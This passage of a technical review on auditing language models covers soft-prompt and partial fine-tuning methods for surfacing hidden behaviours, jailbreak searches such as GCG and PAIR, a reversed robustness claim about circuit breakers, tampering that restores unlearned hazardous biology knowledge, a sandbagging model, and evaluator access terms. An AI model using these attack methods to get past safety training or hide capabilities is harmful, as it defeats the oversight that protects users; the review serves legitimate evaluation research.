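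Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress after several turns of a frustrating conversation, gave a similar result. At 5%, R was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for two harmless control behaviours, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in nearly every sentence. The 0.89 slightly overstates the result, because Gemma already scored 15 for distress before training, and 0 for the controls. Training 5% recovered about 83% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning is also an unstable point of comparison, since Gemma's score reached 61 after 20 steps and had fallen to 39 by the end.

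Kane and colleagues say that they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit and that its rates of false alarms and misses are unknown. They also don't know how closely the examples must match the hidden behaviour. A positive result doesn't show which situations trigger the behaviour, so a developer would still have to find out when users might encounter it.

The method might work best after an investigator agent has made its ten guesses, each of which could become a set of examples. On a model of Gemma's size, one run took about one GPU-hour, so testing ten guesses at three values of p and at 100% would take about 40 GPU-hours, or twice that with a control model. Fine-tuning services would have to let users train only part of the parameters, a change Kane and colleagues suggest.

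### Reading a trained soft prompt

A soft prompt can be useful even when the auditor has no guess about the behaviour, if there are data that the behaviour has influenced. The auditor trains the prompt's vectors to make those data more probable, which does not require naming the behaviour. The difficult part is then working out what the vectors mean.

Looking up the nearest token to each vector is unreliable, because Khashabi and colleagues could make a working soft prompt round to almost any text they chose. This was easier with longer prompts. With only four vectors, they struggled to get close to a chosen text without losing accuracy. The nearest text is therefore especially unreliable for a soft prompt long enough to capture a complicated behaviour.

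More recently, researchers have tried asking the model to describe a soft prompt. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026) reports that a model could not describe an ordinary soft prompt trained to make it answer in Spanish. In a sparse autoencoder, the vector activated few or no features, whereas a real word such as "dream" activated features for sleep and for verbs. The model could describe a vector trained inside a short phrase, in place of the missing words after "Please", and its answer was that it had been told to respond in Spanish.

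The evidence is a set of examples rather than a scored test, and some of the descriptions were made up. When describing a soft prompt that imitated a steering vector for dramatic, literary replies, the model named real authors such as J. G. Ballard but also characters who don't exist. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have trouble telling which descriptions were useful.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that don't visibly contain it. In the standard example, a "teacher" model is instructed in its system prompt to love cats and then writes thousands of number sequences. A "student" model fine-tuned on those sequences may come to prefer cats too.

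In theory the teacher's prompt is recoverable, because the average loss on the data under any other system prompt s is

L(s) = H + KL(s)

H is the unavoidable randomness of the teacher's replies and doesn't depend on s. KL(s) measures how far the model's predictions with prompt s are from its predictions with the teacher's prompt. It is zero when the two prompts are the same, and Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other prompt reaches zero. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, so with a real dataset the best-scoring prompt is likely, but not certain, to resemble the teacher's.

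Their method, SALVE, finds such a prompt in three steps:

1. Train a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the data, in the position of the system prompt.
2. Ask the same model to repeat its system prompt, and sample a sentence many times.
3. Put each candidate sentence in the system prompt as ordinary text, measure the loss on 256 training examples, and keep the best four. Sample continuations of these and repeat for up to 12 rounds.

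The third step makes the descriptions more trustworthy because it keeps a sentence only if its words help to predict the data without the vectors. The soft prompt's position may also matter. System prompts usually contain instructions, so placing the soft prompt there may have the same effect as the phrase beginning with "Please", which would explain why ordinary soft prompts were readable here.

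Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on Qwen2.5-7B with four animals and five runs for each:

| System prompt | Loss on new data | Runs that named the animal | Model gives it as its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO, an earlier method that also asks the model | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA, a gradient search over text | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
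| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| OPRO, in which a language model writes the prompts | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| None | 0.523 | – | 4% |

GBDA's gibberish prompts closed about 63% of the gap in loss between no prompt and the teacher's own prompt, compared with about 76% for SALVE, but they gave no clue to the animal. A low loss therefore doesn't make a prompt informative, and the method needs the fluent sentences that the model supplies. Choosing the best of many complete descriptions, without building them sentence by sentence, also identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs, so most of the improvement over LARGO probably came from sampling and checking many candidates.

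Hu and colleagues also used real preference data, from which another method had selected pairs of replies that would make a model sycophantic or malicious. A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about the effect of the data, and a second model graded the guesses. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that usually led to a correct guess. Prompts recovered from randomly selected data almost never did, so the guesser wasn't just naming common faults. The recovered prompts also contained unrelated material. For example, one that correctly pointed to sycophancy also described the assistant as very judgmental about carbs.

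A description of the training data may not be true of the model trained on it. SALVE named the animal even for datasets that barely changed the Llama students. To examine the finished model instead, an auditor could sample its replies to ordinary questions, train a soft prompt that makes the original model imitate them, and read the soft prompt. This requires access to the original model and would miss any behaviour that doesn't affect ordinary replies.

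The closest experiment to this case by Hu and colleagues replaced the teacher's system prompt with a learned steering vector, so no text prompt had produced the data. SALVE still recovered the animal in some cases, but much less reliably. In about a third of all runs, it evaluated a description that named the animal and then rejected it, apparently because a more generic description predicted the numbers better. An auditor should therefore also read the rejected candidates and test any suspicious one with new prompts or limited fine-tuning.

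## What a test at one access level says about attackers at another

Evaluators often have one kind of access to a model and worry about people who have another. A developer with the weights may want to know what customers could do through a chat window, while an outsider with text access may want to know what a thief could do with the weights. In either case, the evaluator needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker can see and change and what resources they have. The evaluator also needs a reason to think the test result carries over to that attacker.

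An evaluator may assume, without giving a reason, that no text will work if a text search fails, that a text user could do whatever a soft prompt did, or that text will fail if soft prompts fail.

### When a text search finds nothing

If a search finds a prompt that works, anyone can check it, but if it finds nothing, either no such prompt exists or the search missed it. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) analyses this asymmetry for attacks that reword a sentence, such as a piece of financial news, to change a classifier's output. A finite search matches the ideal attacker in the paper's theory only if its candidates come close enough to every permitted rewording. That is conceivable for small changes to one sentence, but no search can cover the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

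Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how much the text searches of the time missed. They first gave two gradient-guided methods, ARCA and GBDA, up to 30 tokens to make chat models produce a chosen toxic word or phrase. ARCA, the stronger method, succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-2 but at most 8% on Vicuna, which had safety training. The low rate on Vicuna suggests a weak search rather than effective training, because ARCA also did poorly on LLaMA, the model without safety training that Vicuna was built on. When the 30 tokens came before the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 2% of cases on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna.

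To settle the matter, they built harmless test cases on GPT-2 in which a solution was certain to exist:

1. Take a short piece of text that nearly always has the same continuation. After "Barack", for example, the model nearly always writes "Obama".
2. Try a huge number of token sequences in front of it, up to a million, and record the rare continuations. With "The first name [" in front, the model might close the bracket after "Barack" instead.
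3. Make a rare continuation the target, and see whether the search method can find any sequence that produces it.

The targets had a frequency of about one in a million, and the known solutions were 2 to 20 tokens long. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens as the known solution, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

At those rates, a failed search was weak evidence that no working text existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists. If the search finds a working text 11% of the time when one exists, a failure lowers that probability only to 47%. With a search that succeeds 90% of the time, a failure would lower it to 9%.

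Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept both images and text. Pixel values change in such small steps that gradient descent works on them almost as it does on continuous vectors. The image encoder turns the picture into vectors that take the place of token embeddings, so an optimised picture works much like a soft prompt. The attack succeeded every time on all four models they tested, some of which were built on Vicuna. They conjectured that better text searches could do the same to text-only models.

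Much stronger text searches followed, from GCG later the same year to the attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each of 12 defences in 2025. *MixAT* (2025), a study of training models to withstand attacks, ran several text attacks on open models without extra defences. At least one attack worked for 90% of the harmful requests on Llama3-8B and for all of them on Zephyr-7B. GCG alone worked for only 47.5% on Llama3-8B, so a tester who ran only GCG would have missed nearly half of the requests for which some attack worked.

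A failure therefore means more today than it did in 2023, provided that the tester uses several strong methods and has seen them succeed on similar models. If the tester draws 10,000 prompts independently at random and none works, the tester can also be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of prompts from the same source would work. But someone who sent 100,000 such prompts might still find up to 30 that work, and the bound doesn't apply to an attacker who improves prompts step by step, because those prompts aren't drawn at random.

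### When a soft prompt succeeds

A soft prompt that produces a behaviour proves that someone with the weights can produce it. Someone who can only enter text could produce the same behaviour only if some text has the same effect and they can find that text.

There may be no text that has the same effect as a successful soft prompt. A vector can carry thousands of times as many bits as a token, so the soft prompt may itself contain the answer. Even if such a text exists, rounding the vectors to the nearest real tokens often fails to find it. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) compares how far a trained vector can move before it stops working with how far away the nearest real tokens are, and finds that the tokens are often too far away. That rules out only the nearest text, and a quite different text might still work.

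A tester who wants to make a claim about text users should therefore repeat the search with real tokens. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does this for process reward models, which score the steps in another model's reasoning, because continuous vectors don't occur in practice. Each position in the prompt starts as a mixture of tokens, with a probability pᵥ for each token v in the vocabulary. A penalty then pushes the mixture towards a single token:

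penalty = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

The penalty is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens have equal probability. Raising the penalty's weight during the search gradually turns the token mixtures into text. On one model, Skywork-7B, 50 real tokens raised the average reward from 0.287 to just 0.352.

Services that accept images are a partial exception, because ordinary users control a nearly continuous input. A 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours has about 150,000 adjustable values. An attacker still needs gradients to choose those values, so they would have to optimise the image on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. Even so, a successful soft prompt is a more serious warning for such a service than for one that accepts only text.

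When an attack with vectors succeeds, it is sometimes right to infer that one with text will too. Carlini and colleagues based their conjecture partly on the success of their image attacks, and later text searches supported it. A soft prompt's success is a good reason to search harder for a text prompt that works, but it doesn't show that one exists.

### When a soft prompt search fails

The reverse inference, from soft prompts failing to hard prompts failing, has some mathematical support. Every hard prompt is also a possible soft prompt, so the best soft prompt does at least as well as any text of the same length in the same position. Suppose a behaviour appears only when the loss is below 0.5. If the best possible soft prompt of ten vectors had a loss of 2, no text of ten tokens could produce the behaviour.

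A tester, however, knows only the loss the soft search reached. If the search stopped at 2 but the true minimum is 0.1, there could easily be a text with a loss of 0.4. The inference is valid only if the search came close to its optimum, which a tester can rarely prove. Repeating the search may not reveal the problem, as with the original T5 models.

One check that takes little compute is to copy the embeddings of the best known texts into the soft prompt and continue training from there. If the tester keeps the best version, the result can't be worse than those texts. If a soft search from another starting point ends with a higher loss than a known text, it has failed to find the optimum.

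A test that tunes ten vectors can't show for certain what an attacker could do with a text of 500 tokens or a long conversation. If the test computes the loss for only one reply, it also leaves out other replies that would serve the attacker equally well.

Many attacks on embeddings don't search the whole space anyway. They add a small change δ to the embeddings of an existing request and limit its size, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Most other texts lie outside that limit, so the guarantee no longer covers them. One defence, continuous adversarial training (CAT), trains a model to refuse requests despite such small changes. *MixAT* reports these success rates on Llama3-8B, in per cent:

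| Attack | No extra defence | After CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Request in plain words | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| At least one of the text attacks | 90.0 | 82.5 |

The training helped a great deal against GCG but not at all against PAIR. A rewritten request can be far from the original in embedding space, outside the region the training covered. *MixAT* addresses this by paraphrasing the request first and then adding the small change to the paraphrase. On Zephyr-7B, at least one attack worked for 15% of requests after this training, compared with about 70% after CAT.

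### How a better attack reversed a claim about circuit breakers

A dispute from 2024 shows what can go wrong even when the size of the change has no limit. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) proposed circuit breakers, a training method that diverts a model's activations when it begins to produce harmful content. One of the paper's tests optimised input embeddings to make the model begin with a compliant reply. The attack succeeded in only 15.7% of cases on a protected Mistral model and 9.6% on a protected Llama 3.

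Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found those figures suspiciously low. In other fields, attacks that can change a continuous input without limit should succeed every time, so a failure suggests a fault in the attack. They made three changes:

- They switched to sign-based updates, like those of Schwinn and colleagues, because the original optimiser was very sensitive to the learning rate.
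- They started the vectors from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's. With the x's, the models often produced the target and then just continued with more x's.
- They sampled a reply after every five updates, 20 in all, and counted the attack as successful if any of the replies was harmful.

| Attack on embeddings | Protected Mistral | Protected Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
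| New optimiser and starting values | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies | 100% | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler did this without tuning any settings. The first two changes required no extra computation and were enough to overturn the claim of strong robustness. The rise to 100% is partly due to generating 20 replies, which gives an attack 20 chances to succeed. But one success may be enough for an attacker who can generate as many replies as they like. Schwinn and Geisler also checked 20 successes by hand and found one false positive, on a request for which other replies had succeeded.

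The reversal applies to attackers who have the model's weights. The same attack succeeded in every case on three other open models, including Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. If every model fails a test, an evaluator can't use it to learn which ones would better resist text prompts. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks unrealistically strong as a threat to proprietary models and recommend them mainly for open models and as a sanity check. An evaluator who finds that a model withstood an unlimited soft prompt search should first suspect that the search was faulty.

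### Fine-tuning as a cautious estimate

Evaluators can also use strong access to estimate what attackers with weaker access might manage, much as engineers test a building under heavier loads than they expect it to bear. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. Eight unlearning methods supplied eight versions each, saved at different points in training, and another team had released the remaining one.

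The five attacks on the input text were GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, a version of PAIR, and a prompt written by hand. Of the six tampering attacks, one changed embeddings, one changed activations in a later layer, one removed some of the weights (pruning), and three fine-tuned the model, two on biology papers and one on unrelated Wikipedia text. Every attack was universal, so answer forcing is an unlikely explanation.

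The score was accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would give about 0.25. These are the results for the original model and the best version from three of the unlearning methods:

| Model | Untouched | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
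| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breakers, was applied here to unlearning and had the best overall score for removing the knowledge without harming other abilities. Text attacks recovered 2 of the 44 percentage points that the model had lost, while tampering recovered 40. An evaluator with only text access would have reported that the knowledge was practically gone.

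The fine-tuning was too light to have taught the models much biology. In one variant, a single update on 64 examples from non-hazardous papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. It is much more likely that the update weakened whatever was suppressing the knowledge.

The better of the two kinds of biology fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then repeated the comparison with an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

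That makes fine-tuning a cautious estimate of what text can do, but a cautious estimate isn't necessarily a good predictor. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, gives these figures for each kind of tampering:

| Tampering attack | Correlation with text attacks | Share of text attacks it beat | Average strength relative to text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing embeddings | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99 |
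| Changing later activations | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94 |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72 |
| Best fine-tuning on biology papers | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12 |

Pruning best predicted which models were most vulnerable to text attacks, although it recovered very little knowledge. Fine-tuning on biology papers recovered the most but didn't usefully rank the models, probably because it restored most of the knowledge in nearly every model, however well it had resisted text attacks. Pruning or fine-tuning on unrelated text is therefore more useful for comparing models, while fine-tuning on relevant material is more useful for estimating the worst case. The correlations call for some caution because the eight versions from each method are closely related and aren't independent evidence.

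The embedding attack beat only about half of the text attacks. Che and colleagues limited the size of the change to the embeddings and applied it to one fixed introductory sentence, so the attack could not reproduce many of the text attacks.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

Fine-tuning doesn't always beat text attacks. Text attacks did slightly better on the original Llama, and Niyigaba and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt easily beat fine-tuning on password-locked models. Che and colleagues also tested nine models for compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the five standard text attacks on eight of them, but it generally didn't beat Cascade, a commercial attack that holds a conversation over several turns.

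The text attacks also used little compute. GCG ran 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes, at most a tenth of the 256,000 that Zou and colleagues used. A longer search would probably have narrowed the gap, though it is hard to say by how much. All the models came from one Llama model with 8 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

For a service that accepts only text, a fine-tuning test may greatly overstate the risk, because users can't change the weights, and weight changes can do things that no prompt can. With representation rerouting, a text attacker's best possible score is at least 0.28, because an attack reached it, and probably not much above 0.66. Fine-tuning can't show where in that range the true figure lies. The deployed service may also have filters, usage limits and staff who close suspicious accounts, none of which the test includes.

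The estimate is most useful when the model passes. In a 2025 talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper argued that robustness to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe to deploy) for a closed model. If even fine-tuning can't bring out a capability, a text user probably can't either. But Casper said that the best defences of the time withstood fine-tuning on only dozens of examples. In the study by Che and colleagues, TAR was the only method that withstood most of the fine-tuning attacks, and its models could barely write fluent text, so a developer who insisted on this standard might have had no useful model to release.

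If a model fails a white-box test, the developer of a text-only service has to rely on strong searches for text prompts and on evidence about the service's other safeguards. The developer of an open model can't rely on these, because users can fine-tune the model themselves.

### Which tests fit which attacker

When a model's weights are open or stolen, tampering is the actual threat rather than a stand-in for another attack. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include it. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared set of fine-tuning attacks and attacks on activations. It tries many settings for each combination of attack and model, which seems a sensible precaution after the circuit-breaker dispute.

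A fine-tuning service falls between white-box and black-box access, because the provider chooses the training method and can screen the examples. Screening may not be enough, since fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also brought back some of the biology knowledge. Che and colleagues cite earlier research in which ten examples were enough to get past the safety training of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune. An evaluator should run the test through the service itself, with its screening switched on, and then run a text search on the resulting copy.

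| Attacker's access | Tests that match it | Stronger tests that add caution | Results that don't settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text service | Query searches, human testers and prompts found on other models, all with the service's filters on; text searches with gradients, if the developer can run them | Fine-tuning; soft prompts; optimised images, if the service accepts them | A soft prompt that works; one failed text search |
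| Fine-tuning service | Fine-tuning through the service on both harmful and harmless examples, then text searches on the changed copy | Fine-tuning with full control of the weights | Text searches on the unchanged model |
| Open or stolen weights | Fine-tuning with many settings; soft prompts without a size limit; changes to activations; pruning; text searches | None, since the attacker can do all of this | Any test that relies on filters or monitoring, which the attacker can leave out |

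## What access outside evaluators get, and how to report a result

A developer can run every test described so far on its own model, while an outside evaluator can run only those that the developer's terms allow. Readers of the evaluator's report need to know these terms, because a failed search means much less if the evaluator could only send text.

### Whether an audit needs more than queries

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are not enough to audit an advanced model. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) and backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) as a result. They also may not be able to tell which part of a system produced a response, such as whether the model or a filter refused a request. The choice of queries can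 bias the result, and a developer who knows the queries can change the answers without correcting the underlying fault. Explanations of a model's decisions are also often unreliable when they are based on queries alone.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which means documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. Such information can matter as much to a prompt search as access to the model. For example, Nasr and colleagues' query attack on the defence MELON succeeded more often when they knew how MELON worked.

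Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. Their main reason is that a reply to a query is conclusive evidence of what the system did, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. Queries also don't expose the company's trade secrets, and they cost less than other audits. Auditors can run the same test on any kind of system, before release and even after the developer changes how it trains the model.

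An auditor who queries the service that customers use also tests the filters and instructions around the model. This helps the auditor estimate what customers can do, but Charnock and colleagues point out that these safeguards can hide what the model itself can do. Limits on the number of queries can also leave the auditor with too few replies for a reliable statistic.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient and suggest adding token probabilities or related open models. They doubt that auditors often need the whole training pipeline, since an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. Their case study is a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of hiring software. An auditor can test such software on realistic job applications, but someone looking for a concealed capability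 may need an input that nobody has tried.

Later experiments suggest that queries work well for some purposes and deeper access works better for others. In AuditBench, the tools that most helped an agent find hidden behaviours only sent and received text. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they attacked, nearly always without gradients. But Che and colleagues found that text attacks recovered almost none of the knowledge one unlearning method had suppressed, while tampering with the model recovered most of it. The UK AI Security Institute's blue team did not recognise that the model Cedar was sandbagging until they had trained it.

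Casper and colleagues claim that white-box attacks are more efficient. That claim is therefore doubtful for text prompts, but their case for fine-tuning has become stronger. The success of query tools is a weak reason to withhold deeper access, because an auditor with the weights can still send queries.

How much access is enough also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If a regulator presumes that a model is safe, a weak search that finds nothing leaves that presumption in place, so the developer benefits from giving little access. If the regulator presumes that the model is dangerous, the developer has to show that the search would probably have found the danger, so it has a reason to allow stronger tests.

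### Two scales proposed in January 2026

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time. The last column shows which prompt searches and related tests each level would allow:

| Level | Access and information | When it might be suitable | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, minimal information | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Query searches and prompts found on other models |
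| AL2 | Grey-box, substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities | Also searches scored by token probabilities, and fine-tuning on custom data |
| AL3 | White-box, comprehensive information | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation | Also soft prompt training, GCG and fine-tuning with a custom loss |

An evaluator who suspects sandbagging would therefore need AL2 to train the model on demonstrations, and AL3 to test whether a soft prompt has the same effect.

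In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) rank audits by how much confidence they justify. They describe the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. They propose giving auditors access to model internals in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence required. That could include weights and gradients, but the word "internals" leaves unclear whether an auditor may fine-tune the model.

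### What European law asks for

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This wording could cover gradients and fine-tuning, though the article doesn't name them.

Developers can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes, but it doesn't say concretely when each kind of access is necessary. They match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a company could meet the "best practice" standard with queries alone, and only the "more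 innovative" standard would include gradients.

The code is more specific about time, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had one week. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to tune a soft prompt search, check it on a known case and repeat it after a failure.

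### What evaluators had in late 2026

The "employee-like access" that Anthropic announced for METR in October went to six people. They received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Their ability to compute gradients or fine-tune a model would then depend on what those teams can do, which an outsider can't learn from the phrase "employee-like".

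Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, including details of model architectures. That category could affect a report on soft prompts. If the report includes the fact that a soft prompt of ten vectors contained 40,960 trained numbers, a reader can work out that the model's embeddings have 4,096 numbers each.

Redactions can also go much further. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are relying on METR's judgement, although they can't check it themselves.

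OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot programme that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The four organisations taking part have different tasks and terms.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, review selected internal evaluations and use some of their own tools. The published terms don't mention weights, gradients or fine-tuning, and Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. It can ask for more access and will report which requests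 OpenAI approved or declined.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, give Apollo selected models and training checkpoints, and the tools and compute for independent testing. METR can run elicitation experiments on checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It is unclear from these descriptions, or from that of Goodfire's work on model internals, whether an evaluator can backpropagate to the input or fine-tune a copy.

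Early checkpoints matter because tests of the released version may come too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final versions could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development, such as a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. A prompt search on one checkpoint is likewise weak evidence about a version with more training.

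Outside evaluators have had limited roles even when a developer was about to publish a model's weights. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it adversarially to estimate the worst an attacker could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major labs have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change the fine-tuning. Reviewers can catch mistakes in an attack, but evaluators need to run a different attack to learn what it would achieve. Schwinn and Geisler, for example, overturned the claims about circuit breakers by running a better attack.

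### What deeper access costs

The most serious risk is theft of the weights, since a company can't take back a stolen copy. Even an honest evaluator can be a weak point in security. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents that METR considers near misses. In March, attackers stole a key for querying public models and used up a lot of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but the harm could have been much worse if the stolen key had opened a store of unreleased weights.

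Access can also reveal trade secrets without anyone copying a file. Token probabilities can give away a model's internal dimensions, for example, because the model computes its logits as

z = W h

where h is the last layer's vector and W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, each query gives 32,000 logits, but all the results lie in a space of only 4,096 dimensions. Someone who collects 5,000 full lists of logits will find that at most 4,096 of them are independent, which reveals the length of h.

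Evaluators may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. Their fine-tuning data and successful attacks would be useful to criminals. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a company may have few people who know how to set up secure access. Charnock and colleagues think measures from other industries can probably reduce these problems. They suggest temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does, a dedicated contact, and standard terms to avoid long negotiations.

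### Running the search on the developer's machines

An evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights to train a soft prompt. With "de facto white-box" access, the evaluator can run the training through an interface, which could work like this:

1. The evaluator uploads training examples and chooses the number of vectors, their starting values, the learning rate and the number of updates.
2. The developer's machines train the soft prompt, store it and return an identification number.
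3. The evaluator sends new questions with that number, and the interface adds the stored vectors and returns the model's replies.

The same design would work for GCG, with a text prompt as the result. How much such an interface could leak depends mainly on what it returns. For a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, 16 bits per number and a vocabulary of 32,000, the limits are:

| What the interface returns | Most information it can carry | What it could give away |
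|---|---|---|
| Number of correct answers to 200 questions | 7.7 bits | Very little about the weights |
| A text prompt of 20 tokens | 299 bits | A prompt that might also work on the public service |
| A soft prompt of ten vectors | 655,360 bits | The embedding width, and a prompt that anyone with the weights could use |
| One gradient for ten vectors | 655,360 bits | The embedding width and, after many requests, some of the weights |
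| Written replies | Depends on their length | Private text from training, hazardous answers, or examples for training a rival model |

A model with 7 billion weights contains about 112 billion bits at this precision, so carrying that much information would take at least 170,000 of these gradients. A limit on requests therefore protects well against theft of the whole model through the interface. Parts of the model are easier to recover, and Charnock and colleagues mention the embedding layer as one example.

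A designer could expose that layer by accident. Let gᵢ be the gradient for the vector at position i, which soft prompt training uses. GCG uses the gradient for the one-hot vector at the same position, which is

rᵢ = E gᵢ

where E is the embedding matrix. If an interface returned both gᵢ and rᵢ, a user could solve for E from 4,096 independent pairs. Each backward pass on a 20-token prompt gives 20 pairs, so in exact arithmetic about 205 passes could be enough. The embedding matrix has 131 million entries, or about 2% of the model's weights. Keeping the gradients on the developer's machines prevents this, and the evaluator rarely needs to see them.

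Returning only scores would leak the least information, but the evaluator needs to read some replies because an automatic judge can mistake gibberish or a repeated question for success. A reasonable compromise is to let the evaluator read replies on the developer's premises and leave with only the scores and a few approved examples.

The evaluator also has to trust that the interface runs the right model and carries out the training correctly. The evaluator can check the training by asking the developer to load an open model, then running the same search on a separate copy and comparing the results. This doesn't show which model the developer loads for the real test. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that a computation was correct without revealing its data, might eventually help, but Charnock and colleagues say that such privacy-preserving tools still need to become more efficient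 for very large computations.

The developer's machines also receive the evaluator's questions, so the developer could train the model to pass them. The evaluator should therefore hold back some questions until the developer has stopped changing the model.

### What a report should state

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, does cover the conditions of outside evaluations in general, and Transluce plans to use it in its report on OpenAI. A report on a prompt search needs more technical detail.

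Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget facts about some fictional novelists, and an evaluator with access to the model's weights trains soft prompts to recover those facts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | What to state | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and date of the test | The checkpoint after unlearning, tested in November |
| Access held | What the evaluator could send, see and change, and which requests the developer refused | Full weights; no requests refused |
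| Safeguards | Which filters, instructions and limits were on | All filters off |
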